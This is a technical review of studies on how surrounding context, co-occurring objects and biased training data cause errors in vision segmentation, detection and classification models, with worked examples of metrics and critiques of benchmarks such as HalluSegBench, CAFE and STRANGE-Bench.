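Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, tested an object detector on BDD100K, a segmentation network on Cityscapes and another on railway scenes. They started with a list of properties that safety experts care about, such as age, clothing colour and occlusion. They used CLIP to tag each pedestrian with these properties, then ran a search program to look for the tags, or pairs of tags, with the most errors. Before tagging, they cropped each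 photograph to the pedestrian, which made the tags more reliable but removed most of the information about what was next to the person.

Their work on faulty tags would matter for any count of people between cars. If a fraction *p* of the tags is right, then

observed error rate = *p* × (error rate where the tag is right) + (1 − *p*) × (error rate where it is wrong).

Suppose a model misses half of the people between cars and a tenth of the others, and that 60 percent of the "between cars" tags are right. The observed miss rate for people tagged "between cars" would be 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10, or 34 percent, which hides much of the difference between the two groups. Gannamaneni and colleagues measured the same effect on 202,599 celebrity portraits with existing labels, using a classifier that should have recognised a person in each. According to those labels, the classifier failed on 69 percent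 of the women wearing hats. With CLIP's tags, the apparent rate was 38 percent, and a correction for faulty tags raised it to 61 percent.

Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, comes closer to the parking case, because one of his slices contains frames where a detected person is near or overlaps a vehicle. He uses this as a stand-in for occlusion, so the slice includes both people hidden behind a van and fully visible people beside one. He took 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset of driving scenes and tagged them for this and other risks, such as small pedestrians and crowds. He compared 200 random frames with the 200 that had the highest risk scores. The detector was YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model.

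The near-vehicle tag applied to 15 percent of the random frames and 61 percent of the high-risk ones. The detector missed 95.5 percent of pedestrians in the random frames and 87.3 percent in the high-risk frames. This difference does not show that people near vehicles are easier to detect, because the tag came from the detector's own boxes, and a frame in which it missed everyone could never receive the tag. Hüger also warns against reading the difference as better performance. His main result is that 98.5 percent of the high-risk frames contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0 percent of the random ones. Much of that gap follows from the definition, which counted a frame only if it had a risk tag. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 had no risk tag, so a random sample would score about 37 percent on average even if every tagged frame contained a miss.

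Other searches for error slices produce pictures or written descriptions. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) illustrates each of its slices of BDD100K pedestrian errors with 18 sample photographs. *VISLIX* (2025) generates written explanations, one of which attributes a group of missed cars to occlusion, low visibility, darkness, small size and blurry backgrounds. All five causes are plausible, but they call for different remedies, and listing them together doesn't help in choosing one.

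### Separating context from other causes

Occlusion is the strongest alternative to context as an explanation in the parking case. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) collects published results for ten detectors on CityPersons, a set of pedestrian boxes for the Cityscapes photographs. The results are given as log-average miss rates, the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings that allow between one false alarm per 100 images and one per image. These rates were between 5.8 and 7.3 percent for people at least 90 percent visible, and between 32.6 and 53.3 percent for people less than 65 percent visible.

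A difference this large can make context appear to cause errors when it has no effect. One of the detectors, APD, scored 5.8 percent on the most visible people and 46.6 percent on the most hidden. We can treat these as plain miss rates and assume that 80 percent of the people between cars are heavily hidden, compared with 10 percent of those on open sidewalks, and that everyone else is fully visible. The detector would then miss 0.8 × 46.6 + 0.2 × 5.8, or about 38 percent, of the people between cars, and about 10 percent of those on the sidewalk. The miss rate is nearly four times as high between cars, even though the cars in this example affect detection only by hiding people.

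To remove this effect, a researcher could compare only people who are equally visible. Feifel and colleagues offer a way to select them, using the Cityscapes masks to calculate what share of a person's box the person's own pixels fill. If the share is below 60 percent, they check whether objects, other people or both are hiding the person. They class everyone else as clearly visible and split them at a height of 190 pixels, roughly the height of a pedestrian 22 metres away, the distance an automatic emergency brake needs at 30 kilometres per hour. If clearly visible people with cars on both sides were missed more often than other clearly visible people, hidden bodies could not be the main cause. Feifel and colleagues did not design their categories for this comparison, but the masks contain the necessary information.

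Size should also be controlled for, because people between cars may be farther away on average than people on a crossing, and so look smaller. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 148 missed pedestrians by hand and found that small size and occlusion were the main difficulties. Comparing people between cars with people of the same pixel height elsewhere would remove the direct effect of size. It would be best to do this at several heights, because small objects provide little evidence of their own, so a real effect of context should be larger for them. A difference that stays the same at every height would suggest another cause.

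*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* found no apparent correlation between low contrast and low detection scores. This makes low contrast a weaker candidate than size for explaining why a model misses someone in a dark coat in front of a dark car. But the result comes from one older detector and covers all kinds of surroundings, so low contrast could still matter beside cars. A fairer test would compare people who contrast equally with their backgrounds in brightness and colour, some in front of cars and others in front of hedges or walls. If a model missed only the people in front of cars, contrast would not explain the misses.

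Rarity here can mean that people are rare in the training data as a whole, or that they are common overall but rare between cars. UCLA Deep Vision's *Streetview Semantics* (2025), a student project on BDD100K, deals with the first kind. Its starting model labelled about 94 percent of pixels correctly but had an mIoU of only about 4 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile, because with 19 classes they are possible together only if a single class covers nearly all the pixels, which isn't true of street photographs. The project raised the mIoU tenfold through a set of changes that included giving rare classes more weight in training. Since it made several changes at once, the increase can't be credited to the class weights alone.

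If the training photographs contained too few people overall, a model should miss people everywhere, including on open sidewalks. If they lacked only people between cars, the misses should concentrate there. This second kind of rarity is compatible with an explanation based on context, since it is one way a model could learn to label the space between two cars as car. Adding training photographs could show which kind of rarity is responsible. The shortage was of people in general if extra people on open sidewalks eliminated the misses between cars, and of people between cars if only extra examples of that combination helped.

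The labels may also be wrong. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) examined all 500 Cityscapes validation images, with 11,594 objects, and found that the original labels lacked 11.1 percent of them. After a second round of labelling, 3.8 percent were still missing. *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets* (2022) found other mistakes in the Cityscapes labels, including riders labelled as person. Annotators can also easily overlook a half-hidden person between two cars. If they do, a model that finds the person gets a false positive, and a model that misses the person is not penalised. Official scores could therefore understate how often models miss people between cars. The remedy is for people to recheck the areas around parked cars in the photographs, even where the model and the labels agree.

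Two groups of photographs carefully matched for visibility, size and contrast can still differ in other ways. A car beside a person makes the label "car" more likely, but it also casts a shadow on them, reflects light onto their clothes and adds strong edges next to their outline. A more direct test would keep the person's pixels unchanged and remove the cars from the same photograph.

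## Segmentation experiments that change the surroundings

In an experiment that first appeared in 2018, Shetty and colleagues removed one object from a photograph, filled the gap with plausible background (inpainting), and ran the same segmentation model on both versions. Pixels outside the gap stayed the same. If removing a car changes the label of a sidewalk, the sidewalk's size and contrast can't explain the change, because they are the same in both pictures.

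### Removing one object at a time

The photographs came from ADE20K, a dataset with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. To remove an object, a program widened its outline by a few pixels, deleted everything inside and passed the picture to a network trained to fill such holes. The network filled large holes poorly because it had to generate most of the scene. Shetty and colleagues therefore removed only objects that covered less than 30 percent of the picture, and never removed background classes such as sky and road.

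They summarised the results with a ratio for each pair of classes. For a class *a* and a removed class *b*,

affected ratio(*a*, *b*) = *C* / *N*

where *N* is the number of photographs that contain both classes, and *C* is the number of these in which removing *b* changes the IoU of *a* by at least a threshold *α*. Suppose a test set has four photographs with both cars and a sidewalk, and the threshold is 0.1. These IoU values for sidewalk are invented:

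| Photograph | With cars | Cars removed | Change | Counts as affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | −0.27 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.04 | No |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 | No |

The affected ratio is 2/4, or 50 percent, although removing the cars did clear harm in only one photograph.

In the real experiment, removing cars affected the labelling of the road in 21 percent of images and of the sidewalk in 22 percent. Shetty and colleagues concluded that the model, a version of UperNet, often used cars to tell the two surfaces apart. In one example, it labelled part of the road as sidewalk after the car was removed, though the street had no sidewalk. Removing a street sign or a tree sometimes changed labels far from the edit. Removing a plant affected the labelling of its pot in 50 percent of images, because an empty pot looks like a trash can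 and the model often labelled it as one. Shetty and colleagues consider the link between plants and pots reasonable and harmless, unlike the one between cars and sidewalks.

Shetty and colleagues' conference poster lists five networks with mIoU between 32.4 and 42.0 percent. The strongest network was no less sensitive to the removal of cars than the weakest. Removing them affected the sidewalk segmentation in 22 percent of images for the strongest network and 18 percent for the weakest.

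The ratio counts improvements as well as losses, so the 22 percent may include images in which the sidewalk labels got better. Shetty and colleagues also plotted the average change in IoU for each pair of classes. Most of the changes were losses, but removing a lamp improved the labels of ceiling lights, and removing an armchair improved those of chairs and sofas. In these cases the edit seems to have removed an object that the model confused with its neighbour.

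The parking case involves the same kind of confusion, but the paper's discussion of cars is mostly about roads and sidewalks. The chart of affected classes includes "person" and leaves out any class whose ratios are all 10 percent or less. Removing at least one kind of object therefore changed the labels of people fairly often, but that object may not have been a car.

### The missing car or the edit itself

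Editing the car out of a picture also leaves a synthetic patch in it. Blurred texture or a visible seam in that patch could change the labels by itself.

Shetty and colleagues argue that the ratios count against inpainting damage as the cause, because such damage should appear whichever object they removed, but most ratios were close to zero and only a few were high. However, inpainting damage could also produce this pattern if its effect depends on where the object was. Cars stand on roads and often next to sidewalks, so removing one puts synthetic pixels near the boundary between the two. Removing a painting puts them in the middle of a wall, where they may do no harm.

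The other check is more convincing. The researchers flipped the car's mask from left to right and inpainted the area where it landed, leaving the car in place. The model's labels were almost identical to those for the original, even though the edited picture had a synthetic patch of the same size and shape. However, the evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often flipped masks changed the labels. A count would be useful because any edit might push a few IoU values past the threshold. If flipped masks affected the sidewalk in 8 percent of images, for instance, only about 14 of the 22 percentage points would be attributable to the missing cars.

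Flipped masks also can't reproduce every error that removing an object introduces. A car's outline doesn't include its shadow, so the edit may leave the shadow on the road. If the car hid part of the kerb, the inpainting network may put that part in the wrong place. In both cases, the model would be responding to errors in the edited image.

Even when the car's absence causes the change, that doesn't always mean the model is bad, because a parked car is good evidence of road where the paving is hard to identify by itself. The affected ratio doesn't distinguish unclear paving from sidewalks with a clearly visible kerb, where the car should make little difference.

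### Streets photographed without cars

Unedited photographs avoid synthetic patches altogether. Shetty and colleagues divided 407 validation photographs by whether they contained a car and calculated UperNet's IoU for each group:

| | With cars (258 photographs) | Without cars (149 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Sidewalk | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The gaps are large, but streets with and without cars also differ in other ways. A photograph without cars is more likely to show a country lane or a park path, where the edge of the road may be less distinct. The model may also have been trained on fewer such scenes.

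IoU itself can widen the gap, because it depends on how much area a class covers. Suppose sidewalks cover 10 units of area in the photographs with cars, and the model finds 8 of them but also labels 2 units of other surfaces as sidewalk. The IoU is 8/(10 + 2), or 0.67. If sidewalks cover only 4 units in the photographs without cars, and the model finds the same share of them (3.2 units) and again mislabels 2 units of other surfaces, the IoU is 3.2/(4 + 2), or 0.53. About half of the drop from 0.67 to 0.40 could arise this way without the model relying on cars.

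The missing cars probably cause some of the gap, since retraining on edited photographs raised the scores on carless streets to 0.72 for road and 0.46 for sidewalk.

Another experiment changed the training photographs. Shetty and colleagues trained UperNet on only three classes, car, road and sidewalk, and tested it on photographs that contained just one of them. It scored 0.670 after training on about 5,000 photographs of all kinds, and 0.520 after training on only the 3,317 photographs with at least two of the classes. The second model had no training photographs of a class by itself, but it also had a third fewer photographs overall, and its score on pictures with two or more of the classes fell too, from 0.797 to 0.713. Subtracting this general loss of 8.4 points from the 15-point drop leaves 6.6 points as a rough estimate of the effect of context.

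### Classifiers that find a mouse without looking at it

Shetty and colleagues used the same removal method on a classifier trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. The classifier lists the objects in a picture without marking where they are. To test the computer mouse class, they removed the mouse from one copy of a picture and a different object, such as the monitor or the keyboard, from each of several other copies. They counted a violation if the copy without the mouse got a higher mouse score than at least one copy that still had it.

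A violation therefore means that removing some other object lowered the mouse score more than removing the mouse did. Across all classes, this happened in 34 percent of cases. The test is strict because the more objects a photograph contains, the more chances there are for a violation. The figure was 24 percent when Shetty and colleagues used the average score of the pictures with the mouse instead of the lowest.

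For mouse, the classifier failed in more than 90 percent of cases, although its average precision was 0.88 out of 1. Both results are possible because average precision measures how well the classifier ranks different photographs. In COCO, a mouse usually appears with a keyboard and monitor, so a classifier that recognised computer desks would rank most of the right photographs near the top. Keyboard, sink and tennis racket also had high precision but violations in more than half of cases. Zebras, elephants and giraffes had high precision and few violations, perhaps because the animals themselves look so distinctive.

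A violation can involve one wrong answer or two. In one example, the keyboard score was 1.99 with the keyboard present and the monitors removed, and 4.67 with the monitors present and the keyboard removed. The classifier converts scores to probabilities with a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−score), which gives 88 and 99 percent. With a cut-off of 50 percent, it would correctly report a keyboard in the first picture and wrongly report one in the second. In another example, the sink score was −0.74 with the sink present and 0.60 with it removed, or 32 and 65 percent. With the same cut-off, the classifier would miss the real sink and report one in the picture without it.

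These rates don't apply to segmentation. The classifier's training labels said only that a mouse was somewhere in the picture, so training did little to make it distinguish the mouse from the desk. A segmentation model is trained on the mouse's outline and loses accuracy if it labels the desk as mouse.

### Building the misleading link into the training data

Cars and roads were already linked in the photographs that trained UperNet, and Shetty and colleagues couldn't vary the strength of that link. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, controlled it by choosing the training pictures. One of their datasets shows landbirds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds. The balanced training set has 615 pictures of each of the four combinations. In the biased set, 95 percent of the pictures have the expected background:

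| Training set | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 615 | 615 | 615 | 615 |
| Biased | 1,167 | 62 | 62 | 1,167 |

Both sets contain almost the same number of pictures and equal numbers of the two kinds of bird, so a shortage of data or of one kind of bird can't explain any increase in errors after biased training. The test set contains 642 pictures of each combination, so half of its birds are in front of the unexpected background.

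The other dataset uses unaltered COCO photographs of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors. The balanced training set has 417 photographs of each combination. The biased one has 792 each of indoor cats and outdoor dogs, but only 42 each of outdoor cats and indoor dogs. A program classified each scene as indoor or outdoor using the labels of the surroundings. People checked 200 of the photographs, set aside two as unclear, and agreed with the program on 196 of the other 198.

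Achara and colleagues then sorted the pixels of each animal into three groups: correct, flipped (given the label of the other animal) and missed (labelled background). The flip rate is

flip rate = (animal pixels with the other animal's label) / (all animal pixels)

For instance, if a bird covers 1,000 pixels and the model labels 834 correctly, 126 as the other kind of bird and 40 as background, the flip rate is 12.6 percent and the miss rate is 4.0 percent. Drawing the bird too small raises only the miss rate. Drawing it too large affects neither rate, because the extra pixels lie outside the bird. To check the outlines, Achara and colleagues also calculated an IoU that treats both kinds of bird as a single class.

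They trained U-Nets with two encoders, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer MiT-B2. With standard training, the percentages of animal pixels were:

| Dataset and encoder | Flipped, balanced training | Flipped, biased training | Missed, balanced training | Missed, biased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Birds, MiT-B2 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
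| Cats and dogs, ResNet-50 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Cats and dogs, MiT-B2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 8.3 |

The bird results are strong evidence that a link between object and background in the training data can cause label flips. Achara and colleagues tried four training methods with each encoder, and biased training raised the flip rate in all eight cases, by 3.9 to 7.0 percentage points. The miss rate never rose by more than 1.4 points. These averages include birds in front of their expected backgrounds. If biased training did not affect those birds, the 6.9-point rise for ResNet-50 in the table means a rise of about 14 points for birds in front of the other background.

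The results for cats and dogs are less consistent. The flip rate rose in six of the eight cases but fell in the other two, from 14.9 to 11.1 percent and from 5.3 to 4.5 percent. Achara and colleagues write that a stronger link consistently increased flips in the unusual combinations. That may still be true, because these rates are averages over all four combinations and could fall if flips became rarer for indoor cats and outdoor dogs. But the test set has only 125 photographs of each combination, so some of these differences may be chance.

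A flip rate of 12.6 percent could mean that the model mislabels one bird in eight completely or an eighth of every bird. The paper's pictures show both patterns. The model labels some indoor dogs entirely as cats, and it gives some birds one label on part of the body and the other on the rest. A partly mislabeled bird is easier to notice on a label map than a dog with a perfect outline and the wrong label.

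Achara and colleagues also examined whether the background causes errors when the model labels a picture or earlier, during training. They replaced the whole background of the test pictures with a plain, neutral colour. If the models had learned to recognise the birds equally well and the background only interfered during labelling, the difference between balanced and biased training should have disappeared. It shrank, but models with biased training still flipped more labels. They had apparently learned less about the birds themselves, as the theory of shortcuts predicts.

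In the reverse test, Achara and colleagues covered the bird with the neutral colour and left the background. After biased training, the models still marked the bird's area with an IoU of about 0.80 or more. The researchers take this as evidence that models can locate the bird from the background alone. But the neutral patch had the exact outline of the bird, so the models may have detected the silhouette instead.

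Some flips come with a warning in the model's own probabilities. Achara and colleagues calculated how evenly the model divided its probability between the two animals at each pixel, using the entropy

*r* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of one animal when the two probabilities add up to 1. The entropy is 0.69 for an even split and 0.06 when the model is 99 percent sure. Flips were concentrated in the tenth of pictures with the highest average entropy. After biased training, however, they also appeared in pictures with lower entropy, so a system that sent only its least certain pictures to a person for review would miss more of them.

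### Asking for an object that isn't there

Many newer segmentation models take a request in words, such as "the red cup on the left", and return a mask. In *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models return a mask for an object that is absent from the picture. Their benchmark, HalluSegBench, contains 3,673 pairs of pictures. To make each pair, an image generator replaced one object with a similar one, such as an elephant with a giraffe, and left the rest of the scene unchanged. Human reviewers then discarded pairs with visible faults. The edits don't include people, so the benchmark doesn't test cases like the person between parked cars.

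The first measure is how far the IoU drops when the requested object disappears:

visual drop = IoU(elephant requested, elephant present) − IoU(elephant requested, giraffe present)

The second IoU compares the model's mask with the outline of the giraffe, so it should be zero. Li and colleagues also calculated a textual drop, which keeps the elephant in the picture and changes the request to "giraffe". They report that models generally coped worse with a changed picture than with a changed request, and see this as a sign that the models rely on context. The older model LISA-7B fits this description, with a visual drop of 0.28 and a textual drop of 0.45. Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner, which reason in words before they segment, don't fit it. Their visual drops were 0.53 and 0.48, and their textual drops 0.44 and 0.36. (These figures and those below are for requests that describe an object directly.)

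The visual drop is also hard to interpret by itself. It is 0.3 for a model that outlines elephants with an IoU of 0.8 and wrongly outlines giraffes with an IoU of 0.5, but also for a model that outlines elephants with an IoU of 0.3 and never outlines a giraffe.

The second measure, the confusion mask score, avoids this problem because it uses only requests for absent objects. If the wrong mask covers *C* pixels of the object that is really there and *S* pixels elsewhere, and that object has *M* pixels in all, then

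confusion mask score = (3*C* + *S*) / (3*M*)

A model that returns no mask scores zero, and one that covers all of a 100-pixel giraffe and 30 pixels around it scores 330/300, or 1.1.

Comparing this score between the two pictures in a pair gives some evidence of the scene's effect. The model is asked to find a giraffe where the original picture has an elephant, and an elephant where the edited picture has a giraffe. If only the resemblance between the animals mattered, the two scores should be about the same. But LISA-7B scored 0.31 on the original pictures and 0.73 on the edited ones, and eight of the nine models scored higher on the edited ones, as we would expect if a scene that originally contained an elephant makes a model more likely to find one.

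Other differences between the pictures could also raise the score. The new object is synthetic and may look less like a giraffe than the original looked like an elephant. Its outline comes from another segmentation model rather than from a person. Some models also weren't trained to refuse requests, but this can't be the full explanation, because SESAME was trained to refuse and its score still rose from 0.20 to 0.43.

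Small objects produced more confusion. For LISA-7B, the score on edited pictures was 0.99 for small objects and 0.60 for large ones. This is consistent with an effect of context, but the formula also divides by object size, so the same number of stray pixels raises the score more when the object is small.

### Keeping the object and changing the scene

HalluSegBench isn't a suitable test for SAM 3, a segmentation model from Meta. SAM 3 finds every object that matches a short noun phrase, and the model card in *SAM 3* (2025) excludes complex requests and expressions that refer to a particular object. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called CAFE that uses short names. In 593 of its 2,146 pictures, an image generator left the object alone and replaced the background with one where that object would be unusual. Each of these pictures comes with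 two prompts, one naming the real object and the other naming an object that would suit the new scene. For example, the prompts for a picture of a teddy bear in the snow are "teddy bear" and "polar bear". In 1,111 other pictures, the generator kept the scene and repainted the object, for example by covering a suitcase in giraffe markings.

These are the percentages of misleading requests for which each system returned a mask:

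| System | New background | New surface pattern |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeD | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| SAM 3 | 7.9 | 10.3 |
| OWLv2 + SAM | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| YOLO-World | 70.5 | 18.7 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 98.1 | 90.5 |

Current models therefore still accept names that suit the scene but not the object, though at widely varying rates. Grounded SAM 2 accepted almost every request of either kind, so its 98.1 percent is weak evidence about context. YOLO-World was much more selective with repainted objects, which makes its 70.5 percent better evidence that context matters. Even so, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the misleading names in the background test may be easier to accept whatever the scene. A teddy bear is shaped like a bear, while a suitcase isn't shaped like a giraffe. Requesting a polar bear in the original photograph of the teddy bear would separate the effect of shape from that of the scene,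 but the published rates cover only edited pictures.

A new background rarely made a model miss the real object. Liang and colleagues counted the cases in which a model failed to find the teddy bear when asked for it but marked the same area when asked for a polar bear. With new backgrounds, this happened in 0.3 percent of cases for SAM 3 and at most 1.5 percent for any system. The parking case would be such an error, because a label map allows only one class per pixel and the label "car" replaces "person". But CAFE requests each name separately, so a model can accept both. If it had to choose between them, it might sometimes choose the misleading one.

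Liang and colleagues also let a language model, GPT-5.5, use SAM 3 as a tool and inspect its masks before answering. This reduced errors over the whole benchmark from 21.2 to 13.5 percent, mainly in pictures where the generator had changed an object's material. But errors rose from 7.9 to 12.0 percent in pictures with new backgrounds. The combined system also found more of the real objects, so it may simply have been more likely to accept any request.

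SAM 3's low error rate depends partly on a presence score, its estimate of the probability that the requested thing is anywhere in the picture. SAM 3 multiplies each candidate mask's score by the presence score and discards masks that end up below 0.5. For example, it discards a mask with a score of 0.9 when the presence score is 0.5, because the product is 0.45. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, found that this step also rejects things that are present, depending on the wording of the request. In photographs containing glass, SAM 3 accepted the request "glass" in 93 percent of cases but "see-through object" in only 1 percent. Another part of the model, which draws its map before the presence score is applied, outlined the glass almost equally well for both phrases, with IoUs of 0.88 and 0.84.

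Odd wording probably explains few of SAM 3's correct rejections in CAFE, because the misleading names in the background test are ordinary, such as "polar bear", and SAM 3 nearly always accepts ordinary names for things that are present. But a rejection doesn't show that the snow had no effect on the rest of the model, which may have outlined the teddy bear as a polar bear before the presence score blocked the mask.

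## Detection experiments that put objects in unusual company

Misleading surroundings may make an object detector miss an object as well as mislabel it. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) reported both errors in *The Elephant in the Room*. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it at various positions into a COCO photograph of a living room, and ran the detector Faster R-CNN on each version. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant as a chair. The detector also changed the labels or boxes of objects that the elephant didn't overlap, or missed them altogether.

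The changes in how other objects were detected are the best evidence of an effect of context, because the pixels of those objects were the same in every version, as in the removal experiments by Shetty and colleagues. Errors in detecting the elephant itself are harder to interpret, since its cut-out edges could also have caused them. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often a pasted object has such effects.

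*Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) describes the reverse test, which masks surrounding objects instead of adding one. It compares two detectors on COCO photographs with and without the mask. If both detectors depend on the same pairs of classes, that dependence probably comes from the photographs rather than either detector's design.

### A score for unusual pairs

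An elephant in a living room is obviously out of place, but a systematic test needs a number for every pair of classes. The number of photographs that two classes share isn't enough, because people appear with almost everything. Two recent benchmarks instead use normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(*a*, *b*) = ln[*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))] / (−ln *p*(*a*, *b*))

where *p*(*a*) is the share of photographs that contain class *a*, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both classes.

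Suppose that in a collection of 10,000 photographs, 100 contain a toaster, 200 a microwave and 50 both. If the two objects were unrelated, about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 photographs would contain both, so they appear together 25 times as often as expected by chance. Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) divides the log of that ratio by the negative log of the fraction of photographs containing both. Here it is ln 25 / −ln 0.005 = 3.22/5.30, or 0.61.

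Suppose also that 1,000 photographs contain a car, and only one of these contains a toaster. The number expected by chance is 10, so the numerator is ln 0.1, or −2.30. The denominator is −ln 0.0001, or 9.21, and the NPMI is −0.25. A score of 0 means that two classes appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means that neither appears without the other. The score approaches −1 as joint appearances become rarer, but the formula is undefined for a pair that never appears together because it would require the logarithm of zero.

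NPMI doesn't account for where the objects are. A photograph of a person between two parked cars counts the same as one of a person on the sidewalk across from them. Since street photographs often contain both people and cars, the person between the cars would probably not score as unusual. Experiments based on NPMI therefore test whether unusual combinations of objects cause errors, but they don't test the effect of unusual positions.

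### Cows with birds and cows with clocks

In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) used NPMI to sort real photographs. For each of the 80 COCO classes, they ranked the other classes by their NPMI with it in 117,266 training photographs. They counted roughly the top fifth as typical companions and the bottom fifth as unusual ones. For a cow, a bird is typical and a clock is unusual. A validation photograph of a cow went into the typical set if it contained at least one typical companion and no unusual ones, and into the unusual set if it contained at least one unusual companion and no typical ones. The researchers then removed typical photographs until the two sets had about the same number for each class.

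Every model scored higher on the typical set:

| Model | Type | Score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, Swin-L encoder | Detector | Average precision | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | Detector that takes text prompts | Average precision | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 with a linear classifier | Classifier | F1 | 8.6 |
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 encoder | Detector | Average precision | 9.5 |
| CLIP | Model that matches pictures with text | Average precision | 9.5 |
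| OpenCLIP | Model that matches pictures with text | Average precision | 11.0 |

F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where the counts are of classes in each picture instead of pixels. Gairola and colleagues also report a gap for a fifth family, language models that accept images. They compare models only within a family because scores aren't equivalent across families, so the table doesn't rank detectors against classifiers.

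The nearby objects may not cause all of these gaps, because the two sets contain different photographs. For instance, a cow pictured with a clock might be smaller or partly hidden. The sets are also small, with 465 typical and 389 unusual photographs, and 28 of the 64 classes have fewer than three unusual photographs each.

If unusual companions cause the gap, a stricter definition of "typical" and "unusual" should widen it. Gairola and colleagues tried five definitions on a ResNet-50 Co-DINO with standard training. The gap was 9.2 points when they used the top and bottom halves of each ranking, 9.2 with the top and bottom fifths, and 4.9 with the top and bottom tenths. They emphasise that the gap never disappeared. But it didn't consistently widen as the definition got stricter, so its size probably depends a good deal on which photographs happen to qualify.

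A larger dataset, Objects365, provides about 4,000 photographs for each set. The same detector's gap on these photographs was 2.4 points with the NPMI scores from COCO and 4.6 points with scores calculated from Objects365 itself. The detector also did worse overall on Objects365. The 4.6-point gap was a loss of 13 percent of its average precision, compared with 17 percent on COCO.

### Scenes that no one has photographed

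Nearly half of all pairs of COCO classes never appear together in the 5,000 validation photographs. To test such pairs, Gairola and colleagues created STRANGE-Bench, a benchmark of 5,523 realistic generated scenes. For each scene, a program picks a main object and up to five others, either all typical or all unusual for it. Another program, usually a language model, plans a layout and writes a caption. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large draws the scene, and SAM 3 outlines each requested object. Detectors then search for objects that aren't in the caption, since a stray chair could add typical context to a scene meant to be unusual. Only 44.6 percent of the generated scenes entered the benchmark, partly because of these checks and partly because the researchers cut the typical and unusual sets to the same size.

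The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 Co-DINO (average precision) and a fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier (F1), both with standard training:

| Companions | Co-DINO, typical | Co-DINO, unusual | DINOv3, typical | DINOv3, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| 1 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 79.2 |
| 2 | 87.3 | 79.0 | 89.2 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 86.9 | 78.4 | 88.3 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 85.5 | 77.3 | 88.6 | 48.0 |

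In the scenes without companion objects, only the background varied between typical and unusual, and it made little difference. Adding typical companions lowered both models' scores slightly, perhaps because the scenes became more crowded. Unusual companions lowered the scores much more, especially the classifier's. This fits the earlier finding by Shetty and colleagues that a classifier may depend more on a keyboard and monitor than on the mouse it is meant to find.

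The choice of score may exaggerate the difference between the two models. F1 counts an object as found only if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.5, so a drop from 0.6 to 0.4 turns a detection into a miss. Average precision depends only on how the predictions are ranked, so the same drop may not change it.

Faulty rendering could also produce a gap, because an image generator may draw a zebra badly when the same caption includes a toaster. In a blinded study, people listed everything they could identify in 100 scenes with a single object and 100 scenes of objects that never appear together in the COCO training photographs. They named the main object in 98.3 percent of the first group and 97.3 percent of the second. DINOv3 fell from 98.0 to 67.0 percent, though a version retrained with pasted objects reached 96.0 percent on the second group. Both people and a network of the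 same design could therefore recognise the objects. In a separate check of 330 scenes, quality ratings for typical and unusual scenes differed by only 2.2 percentage points on average. Both studies used an earlier version of the benchmark, which had gone through fewer checks than the final one.

Gairola and colleagues also redrew some of the scenes with a smaller image generator. With three companions, Co-DINO's gap rose from 7.6 to 10.6 points, while Grounding DINO's fell from 3.6 to 1.8. So the gap doesn't depend on one generator, though its size may. Small objects probably don't explain the gap either, because in scenes with the same number of companions, the median object covered nearly the same share of the picture whether the companions were typical or unusual. The captions also specified that every object be fully visible, which should have limited occlusion.

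The checks may have made the benchmark too easy. The program discarded a scene if, after three attempts at drawing it, SAM 3 still failed to find a requested object. Some of these may have been good pictures in which the unusual combination of objects misled SAM 3. Grounding DINO was also used to reject scenes in which it found unexpected objects, so its small gap on the benchmark could partly reflect the removal of its own false alarms.

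### More data, larger models and the position of objects

Training on more pictures didn't make models less dependent on which objects usually appear together. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and OpenCLIP from about 2 billion, but the average gap on STRANGE-Bench was 10.8 points for CLIP and 14.7 for OpenCLIP. Across three generations of DINO models of similar size, each trained on a larger collection than the last, the gap rose from 19.3 to 21.5 and then 23.9 points. This agrees with the argument by Geirhos and colleagues that larger datasets also contain the natural correlations that models use as shortcuts. But the DINO generations also differ in their training methods, so the extra pictures may not be the only reason for the increase.

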